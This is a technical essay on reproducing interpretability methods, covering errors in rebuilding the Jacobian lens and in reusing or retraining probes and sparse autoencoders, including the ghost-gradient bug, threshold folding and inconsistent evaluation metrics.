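Double normalization usually starts with the list of hidden states that Hugging Face's library returns. For GPT-2 and Llama, the last entry in that list has already passed through the final norm, while the others haven't. The list's name doesn't indicate this, and a GPT-2 user asked about it in *Last layer hidden state*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum. A loop that normalizes every entry normalizes the last one twice. Rescaling a vector that already has the right size does almost nothing, but the second pass also applies the gains again. In the example with gains of 2 and 1, the scores go from 1.70 and 1.13 to 2.35 and 0.78. If A and B are the only tokens, A remains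 the top prediction, but its probability rises from 0.64 to 0.83.

In a logit lens plot, this mistake affects only the last row. It can do more damage in a J-lens, which takes derivatives of the final state. If that state is already normalized, J_ℓ includes the derivative of the norm, and the readout then applies the norm again. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online tutorial, avoids this by taking the final residual stream before the norm.

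A good test of a rebuilt lens is to decode the last state and compare the result with the model's own output, though a failure doesn't identify the faulty line. When another user of Hugging Face's forum tried this, the decoded token was the same whatever the question. The most likely cause is the line that reads off the token, which keeps only the prediction at the first position of the array. For the first generated token, the array covers the whole prompt, and the prediction at its first position can't depend on the question. The code also normalized every returned state, so it may have normalized the last one twice, and it subtracted the mean, which is wrong for a model with RMSNorm, but neither mistake would make the output constant.

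A lens can also apply the norm's gains twice if weight processing has folded them into W_U and the lens has its own copy of the original norm. *Combing the Tuned Lens and the Transformer Lens*, the tuned lens project's tutorial for TransformerLens users, therefore turns folding off when it loads GPT-2.

The tutorial keeps the other defaults, however, including one that centres the residual stream. If the tuned lens learned from uncentred activations, as seems likely, every entry of its input is now missing a constant, m. The corrected vector is then off by m times A_ℓ applied to a vector of ones. The final norm cancels this error only if A_ℓ maps a vector of equal entries to another vector of equal entries. The identity matrix does, and training starts from the identity, so the effect may be small. The tutorial doesn't compare the two versions.

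### What a J-lens rebuilder has to match

Anthropic released a reference implementation, *jacobian-lens*, with the paper but doesn't maintain it. Other people have since fitted J-lenses to many open models, some with that code and some with their own. Their settings vary a good deal, partly because the paper can be read in more than one way.

A rebuilt lens can, for example, use a different target layer from the original. The formula and pseudocode by Gurnee and colleagues take derivatives of the last layer's output, but their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes made the readouts noisier. The reference code defaults to the last layer, according to *DAPO Math Jacobian matrices* and *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)*, two fits that follow it. Copying the formula therefore produces different matrices from copying the experiments.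 Gurnee and colleagues found only small differences in quality between such variants on Sonnet 4.5, but a test that compares the numbers in two matrices could still fail.

The averaging is easier to get wrong. A two-token prompt has three derivatives: D₁₁ and D₂₂, from each position to itself, and D₁₂, from position 1 to position 2. The reference code sums the effects on all target positions and then averages over source positions, which gives (D₁₁ + D₁₂ + D₂₂)/2. *JLence*, an independent rebuild, divides the same sum by the number of pairs, which gives (D₁₁ + D₁₂ + D₂₂)/3. Someone could also read the formula as an average over targets for each source, followed by an average over sources. That gives D₁₁/4 + D₁₂/4 + D₂₂/2, where D₂₂ has twice the weight of each other derivative.

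For prompts of S tokens, JLence's matrix equals the reference version times 2/(S + 1), or about 0.016 when S is 128. The norm removes this factor, so the readouts agree. The factor still matters when someone adds J-lens vectors to activations at a fixed strength. The third reading changes the mixture of derivatives, which rescaling cannot undo.

Prompts of unequal length raise a similar problem. The reference method averages within each prompt and then across prompts, so every prompt counts equally. If a reimplementation pools positions from all prompts, longer prompts count more.

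Early tokens need care because some have very large activations. They also have the most influence under the reference method, since the first of 128 positions contributes 128 derivatives and the last contributes one. Gurnee and colleagues included the early positions by default and saw no meaningful gain from leaving several out. The Qwen3-8B fit skipped the first 16 positions, as did a DeepSeek fit in *jspace-lenses*, which also follows the reference code. This setting mattered a great deal on GPT-2.

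Gurnee and colleagues built the J-lens by averaging across 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. On Sonnet 4.5, 10 prompts were enough for the J-lens to beat the other two lenses in tests of whether it could find concepts the model was using. According to the README for the reference code, about 100 prompts is usable. A research engineer reports in *Anthropic's J-Lens* that for GPT-2 medium, the estimation error fell with the square root of the number of prompts and was about four times larger at layer 4 than at layer 20. A prompt count that is adequate for a model's middle layers may therefore be too small for its early layers.

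Computing an exact Jacobian takes one backward pass (the computation that produces derivatives) for every entry of the residual stream vector, or 4,096 passes per batch of text for Llama 3.1 8B. A separate project, also called *jspace-lenses*, instead used 32 random projections with 1,000 prompts. Each pass computes zᵀJ for a random vector z, and the average of z(zᵀJ) over many draws approaches J.

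If the code draws new vectors for every prompt, it uses 32,000 in all, and the standard variance formula gives an error of at least √(4,096/32,000), or about 36 percent of the matrix's overall size. The strongest words in a readout can survive that much noise, but weaker ones may not. If the code reuses the same 32 vectors, the result has a rank of at most 32, so every output is a mixture of the same 32 directions, which would lose most of the matrix. On GPT-2 medium, the research engineer needed 562 to 858 of the 1,024 dimensions to capture 90 percent of the Jacobian's variance.

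### How close the rebuilds come

The page for *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a set of lenses for 24 checkpoints of one model, gives the clearest account of drift in a J-lens. Its author made four wrong attempts, and "none of them produced a visible symptom when wrong." The code used the input of each block where the reference code uses the output, aimed at the wrong target layer, included positions that the published lens excluded, and pooled the averages incorrectly. The author found the errors only by trying to reproduce a published lens for Qwen3.5-4B.

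Using the block's input amounts to reading the neighbouring layer, and the resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the published ones, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. After all the corrections, the cosine similarity was 0.9984, and the vectors' lengths agreed to within 0.2 percent.

A cosine of 0.96 between two lenses is a larger mismatch than it appears. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a change at layer ℓ also travels straight to the end, and every J_ℓ contains something close to the identity matrix. For OLMo 3, a model with random weights scored 0.509 against the fully trained one, and subtracting the identity part reduced the score to 0.008. Sampling also lowers similarity. Two lenses for the same OLMo checkpoint, each fitted on a different 25 prompts, scored only 0.987. Anyone who compares lenses fitted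 on different texts could therefore easily attribute a 0.96 to the choice of text. Fitting both on the same prompts is much safer.

The page is also an example of a variant being mistaken for the standard. Its author writes that the target is not the last layer, which was true of the lens they matched. That lens seems to come from a collection by Camila Blank, who worked on Neel Nanda's replication. The OLMo settings are the same as Nanda's, but the reference code's default is different. A reader who followed this advice and then compared the result with a lens fitted on the default settings would create a new mismatch.

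*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (Nanda, 2026) describes a replication that began from an advance draft of that paper. Nanda, Blank and Agam Bhatia fitted a lens to Qwen 3.6 27B and reproduced several of the paper's experiments. They found that a coding agent could rebuild the method fairly well from the paper, though Nanda strongly recommends checking its work. The replication is good evidence that the method works outside Anthropic and on another company's model. It is weaker evidence that the rebuilt lens matches the original exactly, because the team was looking for broadly similar phenomena, which a lens that was off by one layer might also have produced.

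| Fit | Model | Target layer | Prompts | Early positions skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Second-to-last | 1,000 | None |
| *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* | Qwen3-8B | Last | 1,000 | 16 |
| Nanda | Qwen 3.6 27B | Second-to-last | 25 | 4 |
| *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* | OLMo 3 7B | Second-to-last | 25 | 4 |
| *Anthropic's J-Lens* | GPT-2 medium | Last | 100 | 16 |

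JLence rebuilds the method from a blog post's description, with no code to copy. It covers Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its logit lens matches each model's own output exactly at the last layer, which rules out a double or missing norm there. JLence reproduced five of the six main findings. One test used a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the J-lens ranked "Paris" between 2 and 4 in layers 7 to 13, while the logit lens ranked it between 173 and 7,962 in the middle of the model.

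JLence did not reproduce the selectivity finding of Gurnee and colleagues, who damaged complex reasoning much more than routine language by removing the content that the J-lens reads. In JLence's experiments, removing the same number of random directions did about as much harm as removing that content, or more. JLence's author attributes this to the small size of the models, and also notes that Anthropic chose what to remove by a different procedure. Drift is a third possible explanation, since the author reports no comparison with a lens made with Anthropic's code.

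### The J-lens loses on GPT-2

The best-documented negative result comes from a LessWrong post by a self-described beginner who had AI write all the code. The experimenter had only an Intel Mac, which current versions of PyTorch no longer support, so they ported the core of the J-lens to an older setup, using Anthropic's code as a reference. They reported that the J-lens "does not work" on GPT-2 small or medium.

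The main test used 60 new prompts. At each layer, the experimenter recorded the rank each lens gave to the token the model itself would predict next, where a lower rank is better. On GPT-2 small, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. Its median rank was in the thousands in the early layers, where the logit lens never did worse than 43. On GPT-2 medium, the J-lens did worse at 22 of 23 layers. Its single win is doubtful, since the post gives the J-lens a rank of 221 at that layer and the logit lens 220.

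A second test covered the tokens one to five places further on, because the J-lens takes later positions into account. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the J-lens was worse by 8 to 9 nats at every distance, so the logit lens gave the tokens thousands of times more probability. On GPT-2 medium, the gap was smaller at all five distances, though it grew from 4.97 nats at the first to 7.28 at the last. The smaller gap gives little support to the experimenter's view that the GPT-2 medium result was a sign that scale made the problem worse.

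The experimenter then tried to get the method to work. The first fit had used 30 sequences, far fewer than the paper's 1,000, but refitting with 150 changed almost nothing. Keeping only the largest 1 percent of the Jacobian's entries seemed to help, and the J-lens now won at 7 of 11 layers. But it produced only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts, all filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often a fair guess, so a lens can score well on this test even if its output doesn't depend on the input. The experimenter rightly reports the improvement as an artefact.

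Skipping early tokens made the largest real difference. The mean rank in the early layers improved from 8,320 with no tokens skipped to 1,937 with 16 skipped and 408 with 32. The ranks in the headline result are about as bad as those with no skipping, so the fit behind it probably included the early tokens, unlike the fits that follow Anthropic's code. Most of the gap in the early layers thus depended on this setting, but the J-lens still lost at all 11 layers, so the setting doesn't explain why it lost.

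### What the two checks covered

Before running these tests, the experimenter checked the port in two ways. With J_ℓ replaced by the identity, the port's output matched the logit lens exactly. A gradient check compared the computed derivatives with the effects of small changes to the network's activations, and the largest relative error was 8.4 × 10⁻⁷. The port passed both checks, but they left most of the method untested.

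The identity check replaces the fitted Jacobian with the identity matrix and compares the result with the logit lens. A difference of 0 shows that the code multiplies the activation by a matrix, then applies the same norm and unembedding as the logit lens. If both lenses call the same function for those last steps, a mistake in that function cancels out and the difference is still 0. Because the check doesn't use the fitted Jacobian, it would pass even if the Jacobian came from the wrong layer, a single prompt or random numbers. It also can't detect a matrix with its rows and columns swapped, because swapping them leaves the identity matrix unchanged.

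The gradient check tests the derivatives, which are easy to get wrong, and an error below one in a million is strong evidence that the code computed them correctly. But it doesn't test whether the programmer chose the right function to differentiate. If the code reads a block's input by mistake, the check changes that same input and measures the effect on the same output, so the results match. A wrong target layer would pass for the same reason. Including the early tokens would also pass, because the code averages over positions and prompts after computing the derivatives. A check like this could therefore miss all four errors in the OLMo case.

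A poor result doesn't always mean there is a bug, either. A similar check in JLence, run on Gemma 2 9B in float32, gave errors of 0.5 percent with a step of 0.1, 7 percent with a step of 0.01 and 33 percent with a step of 0.001. The derivatives were the same each time, but with smaller steps the change in the output was too small to distinguish from rounding error. The GPT-2 experiment avoided this problem by using float64.

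The missing test was to compare the fitted matrices with ones that Anthropic's code produced from the same prompts. This would have checked the layer, the target, the skipped tokens and the averaging together. Where the reference code can't be run, a rebuilder can use a ready-made lens, as the OLMo author did. For example, Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* folder holds lenses fitted with Anthropic's library.

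### Did the test address the paper's claim?

Even a perfect port might have done worse than the logit lens. *Anthropic's J-Lens* describes a separate J-lens fit on GPT-2 medium, using 100 prompts and skipping the first 16 positions. The engineer had checked the estimator against PyTorch's Jacobian function on a toy model, but this J-lens also did worse than the logit lens at matching the model's next token. Two programmers using different settings are unlikely to have made the same mistake by chance, so the J-lens probably does perform worse on GPT-2 medium.

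The engineer could close much of the gap by adding a multiple of the identity, λI, to the Jacobian. At layer 12, the repaired lens scored 0.294 and the logit lens scored 0.275. Some improvement was inevitable, because a large enough λ turns the J-lens into the logit lens. Scoring higher than the logit lens is more interesting, but this result comes from one layer of one small model.

Gurnee and colleagues had reported the same weakness. When they measured how well the three lenses matched the model's next-token distribution, the J-lens came last, behind the logit lens through most of the network. They call this "a feature rather than a defect", since the J-lens is meant to show what the model is processing before it selects a word. Their evidence for the J-lens comes from other tests. On six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept, it found the concept more often than either of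 the other lenses. Removing the J-lens direction for that concept also disturbed the model's output about twice as much on multi-step questions.

There is independent reason to distrust next-token scores as a measure of what a lens reads, even if it is convenient to call a lost comparison "a feature rather than a defect". Gurnee and colleagues found that in the early layers, the tuned lens predicted better only because of its bias term, which is the same for every input. The frequency bias in GPT-2 and the nine filler tokens are examples of the same thing.

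The main GPT-2 test repeats, on a much smaller model, a result from the paper's own appendix, so it doesn't contradict the paper. The test on later tokens comes closer to the paper's claim, because the J-lens is supposed to show what an activation disposes the model to say in future. But a model can be disposed to say a word if the occasion arises without saying it within five tokens. A loss of 8 nats is therefore evidence against using the J-lens to forecast text on GPT-2, but only weak evidence against the claim about intermediate concepts.

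GPT-2 is also an awkward model for testing the J-lens, because the logit lens works unusually well on it and leaves less to correct. But larger models don't consistently favor the J-lens. In JLence's tests of top-token prediction, the logit lens matched or beat the J-lens in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but did worse on the 7B version, scoring 0.027 against the J-lens's 0.107 at layer 19. On the far larger Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens again did worse than the logit lens, although Gurnee and colleagues compared whole distributions as well as top tokens.

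It is not yet known whether the J-lens can find intermediate concepts in GPT-2. A fair test would need questions that GPT-2 can answer and that require an unstated intermediate step, and Nanda similarly advises matching difficulty to the model. GPT-2 small may answer too few such questions for the test to work.

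## What goes wrong when probes and sparse autoencoders are retrained or reused?

Researchers often download a probe or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that someone else trained. The file contains the weights and perhaps a few settings, but it may not document how the training activations were produced.

That omission affects both in much the same way, because a latent's encoder is a small probe that fires when its score is above zero. The March edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal research notes, describes a latent that the researchers selected using a single sentence about Michael Jordan and treated as a probe for basketball.

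### What the weights don't record

One activation can have several layer numbers. In Hugging Face's list of hidden states, entry 0 holds the embeddings, so entry 6 is the output of the sixth block. TransformerLens counts blocks from 0, so the same vector is the output of block 5 and the input to block 6. The twelve SAEs released in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) take block inputs, so the one for layer 6 should be given that vector. Code that uses the output of block 6 instead gives the SAE an activation from one layer too late. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so many of the same latents will probably still fire.

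Libraries can also list the wrong layer. SAELens, which grew out of Bloom's code, keeps a list of published SAEs and their settings. According to Safety's *Sae-lens*, a copy of the library's release notes, version 4.0.9 fixed a typo in an entry for layer 12 and corrected a layer for some SAEs in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection for its Gemma models. It is unclear from the notes whether anyone had used the wrong SAE as a result.

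Token position caused a long dispute over Bloom's SAEs. A reader tried to reproduce the published statistics for layers 1 and 7. The sparsity figures matched, but when the reader replaced GPT-2's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's loss was much higher than Bloom had reported. Bloom thought there was an 80 percent chance of a simple bug, and suspected that the cause was incorrect activations, padding or a different dataset. The reader had already confirmed that nnsight and TransformerLens returned the same activations.

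Bloom then loaded one of the reader's own SAEs and got poor results, which improved after a change to how the decoder bias entered the calculation. When Bloom tried the same change on the reader's other SAEs, it helped only some of them. Logan Riggs, another researcher, traced the problem to text length. Bloom had trained and tested on texts of 128 tokens, while the reader's test used longer ones. With texts cut to 128 tokens, the reader reproduced Bloom's results.

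So neither program's arithmetic caused the disagreement. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position and adds it to the token's embedding, and an SAE trained on only the first 128 positions hasn't been trained on the later ones. One commenter thought this was the likely explanation, and the reader's SAEs for Pythia, which encodes position by rotation, didn't get worse on longer texts. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used texts of only 64 tokens, so anyone who reuses its GPT-2 SAEs should first test them on longer texts.

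The first token's unusually large activation can make an SAE's average squared error over all positions mostly a measure of how well it rebuilds that one vector. If that activation is 30 times as long as the others, its squared length is 900 times as large and makes up 88 percent of the total squared length in a text of 128 tokens. If the trainer left out the first position and the user includes it, the SAE also has to rebuild a vector unlike anything in its training data. The BOS setting determines what the first token is. SAELens had a bug, now fixed, in which the option to add a BOS token didn't work in one case, so a correct configuration file doesn't prove that the code followed it.

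A chat template can also change which token a probe reads. Suppose a truth probe was trained on activations at the last token of plain statements such as "Paris is in France." The template wraps the statement in markers, may add a system message, and usually ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Code that reads the last token will then read that marker, where the activation may depend more on the reply the model is about to give than on whether the statement is true.

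### Scaling and the decoder bias

Many trainers rescale activations before passing them to the SAE. Anthropic's January 2025 *Circuits Updates* multiplies the whole dataset by one constant so that the activations have an average length of √n, where n is the number of entries in each vector. This is meant to make sparsity settings comparable across models of different sizes. Gao and colleagues instead subtract each vector's mean and scale every vector to length 1. A user can build a single constant into the SAE's weights, but per-vector scaling has to stay in the code, which must also save each vector's original length if the reconstruction is to go back into the model.

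For n = 768, √n is 27.7, so if the raw activations have an average length of 100, the scaling constant is 27.7/100 = 0.277. Suppose a latent has a bias of −2 and its weights give a score of 1 on the scaled activation. The total is −1, so the latent should be off. On the raw activation, the score is 3.6 and the total is 1.6, so the latent fires. Recomputing the constant doesn't always help, because the result depends on whether the average includes BOS tokens. If one token in 128 is a BOS token whose activation is 30 times as long as the others, including it raises the average length by 23 percent and makes the constant 18 percent smaller.

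Activation scale also affects how strongly training favors sparsity, and Bloom's readers disagreed about the direction of the effect. If activations double, the squared error quadruples but the penalty on latent activity only doubles. Georg Lang therefore argued that Bloom's SAEs for later layers, where activations are larger, were trained with less pressure to be sparse. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* describes such an inconsistency across layers as a flaw in the original SAE method. Another reader said that Bloom's code divided the error by the variance, which would cancel the error's growth and put more pressure on the later layers. A third quoted the line of code, which divides by the square root of the summed squares, so the error and the penalty both double and their balance stays the same. Anyone retraining these SAEs on another layer would need to see that line, because the two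 verbal accounts imply different corrections.

The decoder bias is another setting that the weights leave open. Many SAEs subtract it from the activation before encoding:

f = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc).

Some sparse autoencoders, including Anthropic's 2025 version, use the plain form f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), while others subtract the decoder bias b_dec from the activation h before encoding it. The weights have the same names and shapes in both forms. With an activation of 3, an encoder weight of 1, a decoder bias of 2 and an encoder bias of −0.5, the plain form gives 2.5 and the form with the subtraction gives 0.5. The two forms can represent the same functions, because replacing b_enc with b_enc − W_enc b_dec converts the form with the subtraction into the plain one. A converted file needs the plain form, since the other would subtract the decoder bias twice.

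The choice can also produce an apparent discovery. Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023) reports that about 60 percent of the latents in a rebuilt SAE almost never fired, and that nearly all of their encoder vectors pointed in the same direction. A second SAE trained with a different random seed found almost the same direction (cosine similarity 0.96), so Nanda guessed that the direction was a property of the model rather than an artefact of training.

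The February 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* gives a more mundane explanation for the shared direction. Some neurons are weakly active on all texts, and subtracting the decoder bias turns their activity into a nearly constant input. This input can act as an extra negative bias, so when training pushes a latent to be inactive, it also adds weight on those neurons. On this account, the shared direction depends on the model's neurons, but it exists because of the SAE's formula and the training pressure to keep latents inactive.

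### The ghost-gradient bug

ReLU is flat below zero, so a latent that never fires gets no training signal and stays dead. The older remedy, resampling, periodically resets dead latents. In January 2024, Anthropic proposed ghost gradients as a replacement. At each training step, the code runs the SAE a second time using only the dead latents, with exp(z) in place of ReLU(z), where z is a latent's value before the activation function. It scales their combined output to half the length of the SAE's reconstruction error and uses the distance between the two as an extra loss. It then rescales this loss to the same size as the ordinary reconstruction loss and adds them.

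Training thus fits the dead latents to what the live ones miss. The exponential is always positive and increasing, so a dead latent's contribution can grow only if z rises, which brings the latent closer to firing.

Bloom's code computed exp(ReLU(z)) instead of exp(z). For a dead latent with z = −2, exp(z) is 0.135, and its slope is also 0.135 because the exponential is its own derivative. The buggy version outputs exp(0) = 1, and its slope is 0 because ReLU is flat at −2. A dead latent has a negative z on practically every input, so its encoder got no gradient from the method meant to revive it.

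The decoder still received a signal because each dead latent output 1. But that output was the same for every text, so the dead latents together could learn only one fixed direction. A test that used only positive values of z would also have missed the bug, because the two formulas agree for those values.

Bloom had changed several other things at once. The earlier SAEs had about 50,000 latents and trained on a billion tokens for 20 hours, with three rounds of resampling. The new ones had about 25,000 latents, trained on 300 million tokens in three hours, and did about as well. For the new SAEs, Bloom also raised the learning rate gradually at the start of training and chose a better initial value for the decoder bias. Bloom attributed much of the improvement to ghost gradients.

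Little in the published statistics looked suspicious. No latents were dead from layer 6 onwards. In the first four layers, between 14 and 20 percent were dead, which looks like a clue now but was considered low at the time. Putting any one SAE into GPT-2 raised the model's loss from 3.3 to at most 3.57.

Someone pointed out the error within a day of publication. Bloom added a note that the bug made the results surprising, then ran ablations, which remove one ingredient at a time. The post gives no figures for them, but Bloom concluded that the SAEs were still good, that the later layers had few dead latents because the SAEs were smaller, and that a correct version of ghost gradients reduced the number further. Bloom wrote that cutting the number of latents had "obscured the buggy implementation". Only the explanation of why training had gone well had to change. A run with 25,000 latents and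 no ghost gradients would have shown this before publication.

In February 2024, Anthropic reported that its own code for the same method had a bug that marked every latent as dead for the first part of training. Removing the bug made the training loss worse.

In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team suggested why Anthropic's bug, which marked every latent as dead at the start, had helped. In the original recipe, the extra loss gives the dead latents a push of fixed total size, so a single dead latent gets a much larger push than each of a thousand would. Treating all latents as dead spreads the push thinly. When the team multiplied the extra loss by the fraction of latents that were dead, results improved, and marking every latent as dead at the start no longer helped. The bug had apparently compensated for a weakness in the method, so someone who followed the published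 recipe exactly would have got worse results than Anthropic did.

DeepMind also found that training sometimes broke down when a supposedly dead latent fired strongly, because exp(z) grows very fast, so it switched to exp(min(z, 0)). Since ReLU(z) is max(z, 0), Bloom's bug differs from DeepMind's fix only in using "max" instead of "min".

| Function | Value at z = −2 | Slope at z = −2 | Value at z = 2 | Slope at z = 2 |
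|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(z), as Anthropic proposed | 0.135 | 0.135 | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| exp(max(z, 0)), Bloom's bug | 1 | 0 | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| exp(min(z, 0)), DeepMind's repair | 0.135 | 0.135 | 1 | 0 |

It isn't clear how useful ghost gradients were to begin with. In DeepMind's tests, on models ranging from one layer to Pythia-2.8B, the original version usually did worse than resampling, and the rescaled version did about as well. The comparison also depended on the hook site. Resampling did relatively better on MLP neuron activations and ghost gradients did relatively better on the MLP's output, even though that output is a linear transformation of the activations plus a constant.

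By March 2024, Anthropic had made other changes to its training, including bug fixes, and several earlier improvements no longer helped. It later dropped ghost gradients because, without them, fewer than 1 percent of its latents were dead at the end of training. A programmer who correctly reimplemented ghost gradients that spring and saw no benefit could easily have suspected a bug in their own code.

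### When folding switches a latent off

The lengths of the decoder's vectors cause another group of errors. A latent with activation 2 and a decoder vector of length 1 contributes the same amount as one with activation 1 and a vector of length 2, but the penalty on latent activity is half as large for the second. Unless the vectors' lengths are constrained, training can reduce the penalty by lengthening them without making the SAE any sparser.

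Nanda's replication was supposed to keep every vector at length 1, but the code only removed the part of each update that pointed along the vector and never reset the length. The vectors could still grow, since a sideways step of 0.1 lengthens a unit vector to about 1.005, and training takes many thousands of steps. Nanda disclosed the bug and warned that it might have affected other results. It may explain why 60 percent of the latents almost never fired, compared with 7 percent in Anthropic's original SAE, where another 4 percent were dead. Nanda instead suspected a simpler resampling procedure, and no experiment distinguished between the two explanations.

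Anthropic's 2025 recipe lets the lengths of the decoder vectors vary and multiplies each latent's activation by its decoder vector's length in the sparsity penalty. After training, it multiplies each latent's encoder weights and bias by that length and divides the decoder vector by it. With ReLU, this leaves the autoencoder's output unchanged, because scaling a score by a positive number doesn't change whether it is above zero.

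The recipe, however, uses JumpReLU, which returns z if it exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose z is 1.5, the threshold is 1 and the decoder vector has length 0.5. The latent fires and contributes a vector of length 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Folding reduces z to 0.75, which is below the threshold, so the latent no longer fires. The threshold must also be multiplied by 0.5, so that the latent fires at 0.75 and, with a decoder vector of length 1, still contributes 0.75. If the threshold stays at 1, decoder vectors longer than 1 cause the opposite error. With a length of 2, a latent at z = 0.8 should be off, but folding raises z to 1.6 and the latent fires.

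Anthropic's published instructions cover rescaling the encoder weights, the encoder bias and the decoder, but omit the threshold. Anthropic's own code may well handle the threshold correctly, but a programmer who followed the instructions exactly would leave it unscaled. The recipe also stores each threshold as its natural logarithm, t, so halving the threshold means subtracting 0.69 from t. Multiplying t by 0.5 instead would change nothing in this example, because a threshold of 1 has t = 0.

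Folding can also change which latents a TopK SAE selects, since it keeps only the k largest scores. If two latents have scores of 3 and 2, decoder lengths of 0.5 and 1, and k is 1, the SAE keeps the first latent. After folding, the scores are 1.5 and 2, and it keeps the second. SAELens now blocks folding for one newer type, the temporal SAE, according to its release notes for version 6.20.0. Since version 6, SAELens has also given each architecture its own class and options, according to its migration guide. That should make it harder to apply a step designed for ReLU to other architectures.

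The weights sometimes suggest that folding has taken place. In the Hugging Face thread *Norms of decoder weights*, the user sjgerstner noticed that the decoder vectors in a set of Google's transcoders (relatives of SAEs that predict a component's output from its input) all had lengths within 0.00000024 of 1. Rounding in float32 would leave a gap that small. The user suspected that someone had normalized the vectors after training but could not find this in the paper. Lengths of 1 are only a hint of folding, and they don't show whether the thresholds were adjusted too.

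Input scaling can go wrong in the same way. According to Safety's copy of the release notes, SAELens 4.0.10 fixed a function that built the scaling constant into the weights without adjusting the decoder bias. For example, suppose a one-dimensional SAE has encoder and decoder weights of 1 and subtracts its decoder bias of 1.5 from the scaled input. With a scaling constant of 0.1, an activation of 20 is scaled to 2, so the latent is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5.

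Correct folding gives an encoder weight of 0.1, a decoder weight of 10 and a bias of 15. The latent is then 0.1 × (20 − 15) = 0.5, and the reconstruction is 10 × 0.5 + 15 = 20. If the bias stays at 1.5, the latent becomes 1.85, nearly four times the correct value, while the reconstruction is 10 × 1.85 + 1.5, which is still 20. In a real SAE with thousands of latents, this mistake would usually make the reconstruction worse, but the example shows that a good reconstruction doesn't prove that the latents are right.

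According to another page of the same release notes, SAELens version 4.3.3 fixed errors in how the library encoded, saved and loaded JumpReLU SAEs. Version 4.3.4 fixed a decoder-length setting that never reached the SAE during training, and the maintainers added a test in the next version to check that all settings reach the SAE. The notes don't give the size of these errors or the results they affected.

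### Retraining from a written recipe

Someone who retrains a sparse autoencoder from a description has to settle many details that the description leaves open or gets wrong. An early version of Anthropic's 2025 recipe gave the range for the initial decoder weights as −1/n to 1/n. The corrected range is −1/√n to 1/√n, which is about 28 times wider for n = 768. The recommended sparsity setting is "around 10" in one place and 20 in another. The recipe also starts t, the log of the threshold, at 0.1. Taken literally, this sets the initial threshold to exp(0.1) = 1.105, but a reader who took 0.1 to be the threshold itself would start about 11 times lower.

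One ambiguity in Anthropic's JumpReLU recipe resembles the ghost-gradient bug. The recipe adds a small penalty to revive latents that don't fire, and the formula subtracts the latent's output from its threshold. A silent latent has an output of 0 and, under JumpReLU, a slope of 0, so this version could lower the threshold but would give the encoder almost no gradient. The name "pre-act loss" suggests that Anthropic meant the value before the activation function, which does have a slope. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* notes that Anthropic published no sample code and that SAELens now supports the method. SAELens users are therefore relying on someone's interpretation of the written recipe.

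A formula and its code can also differ without much consequence. Gao and colleagues define TopK as keeping the k largest scores, whatever their sign. They explain in a footnote that their code also applies a ReLU, and that training looks the same either way because the largest scores are almost always positive. Because they documented this, someone reimplementing the method can see that the difference could matter if k is so large that some of the top scores are negative.

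### One name, several metrics

Even if a retrained SAE is correct, the number used to judge it may not mean what the reader expects. Explained variance, which tripped up the K-means comparison, has at least three definitions. The conventional one adds up the squared errors over all activations and divides by the total squared distance from the mean:

EV_A = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − μ‖²,

where x is an activation, x̂ its reconstruction and μ the mean activation. At the time of that comparison, SAELens and SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE tests, computed the ratio for each activation first and then averaged:

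EV_B = 1 − mean(‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x − μ‖²).

Suppose three activations have squared distances of 1, 1 and 4 from the mean, and squared errors of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The first definition gives 1 − 1.4/6, or 77 percent. The second gives 63 percent, because it gives more weight to activations near the mean. A third definition treats each dimension separately and averages the results. SAEs in the same layer tend to rank similarly under the first two, so the choice between them matters little if everyone in a comparison uses the same one.

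Forgetting to subtract the mean can inflate the explained variance much more. If the mean activation in this example has a squared length of 10, the denominator grows from 6 to 36, and the explained variance rises from 77 to 96 percent. Bloom's original code did not subtract the mean, but the corrected figures were very similar.

The same dispute exposed two more loose definitions. Bloom and the reader had both averaged the squared error over the entries of each activation instead of summing it, as is usual. This made Bloom's figure 768 times too small and the reader's 512 times too small, so the reader's would be 50 percent higher even if the summed errors were equal. They also counted live latents differently. The reader used a sample of 8,192 tokens, but a latent that fires once in 10,000 tokens has a 44 percent chance of staying silent in that sample. Thresholds in published work vary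 too. With ghost gradients, Anthropic counted a latent as dead after 2 million tokens without firing, while Gao and colleagues wait for 10 million.

"Loss recovered" is the share of the loss increase from deleting an activation that the SAE's reconstruction avoids, so it depends on the baseline loss measured after deletion. With the reconstruction from one of DeepMind's SAEs, GPT-2 XL's loss rose from 2.88 to 3.06, while setting the activation to zero raised it above 10. With 10 as the baseline, the score is (10 − 3.06)/(10 − 2.88), or 97.5 percent.

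Gao and colleagues object that deleting the residual stream is so destructive that even a poor SAE scores well. Their largest SAE recovers 98.2 percent by this measure, yet GPT-4 with that SAE inserted does only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. Replacing an activation with its average is a gentler baseline than setting it to zero. Against the zero baseline, Nanda's SAE for an MLP layer recovered 92 percent, and the average alone recovered 25 percent. With the average as the baseline, the SAE would score 89 percent.

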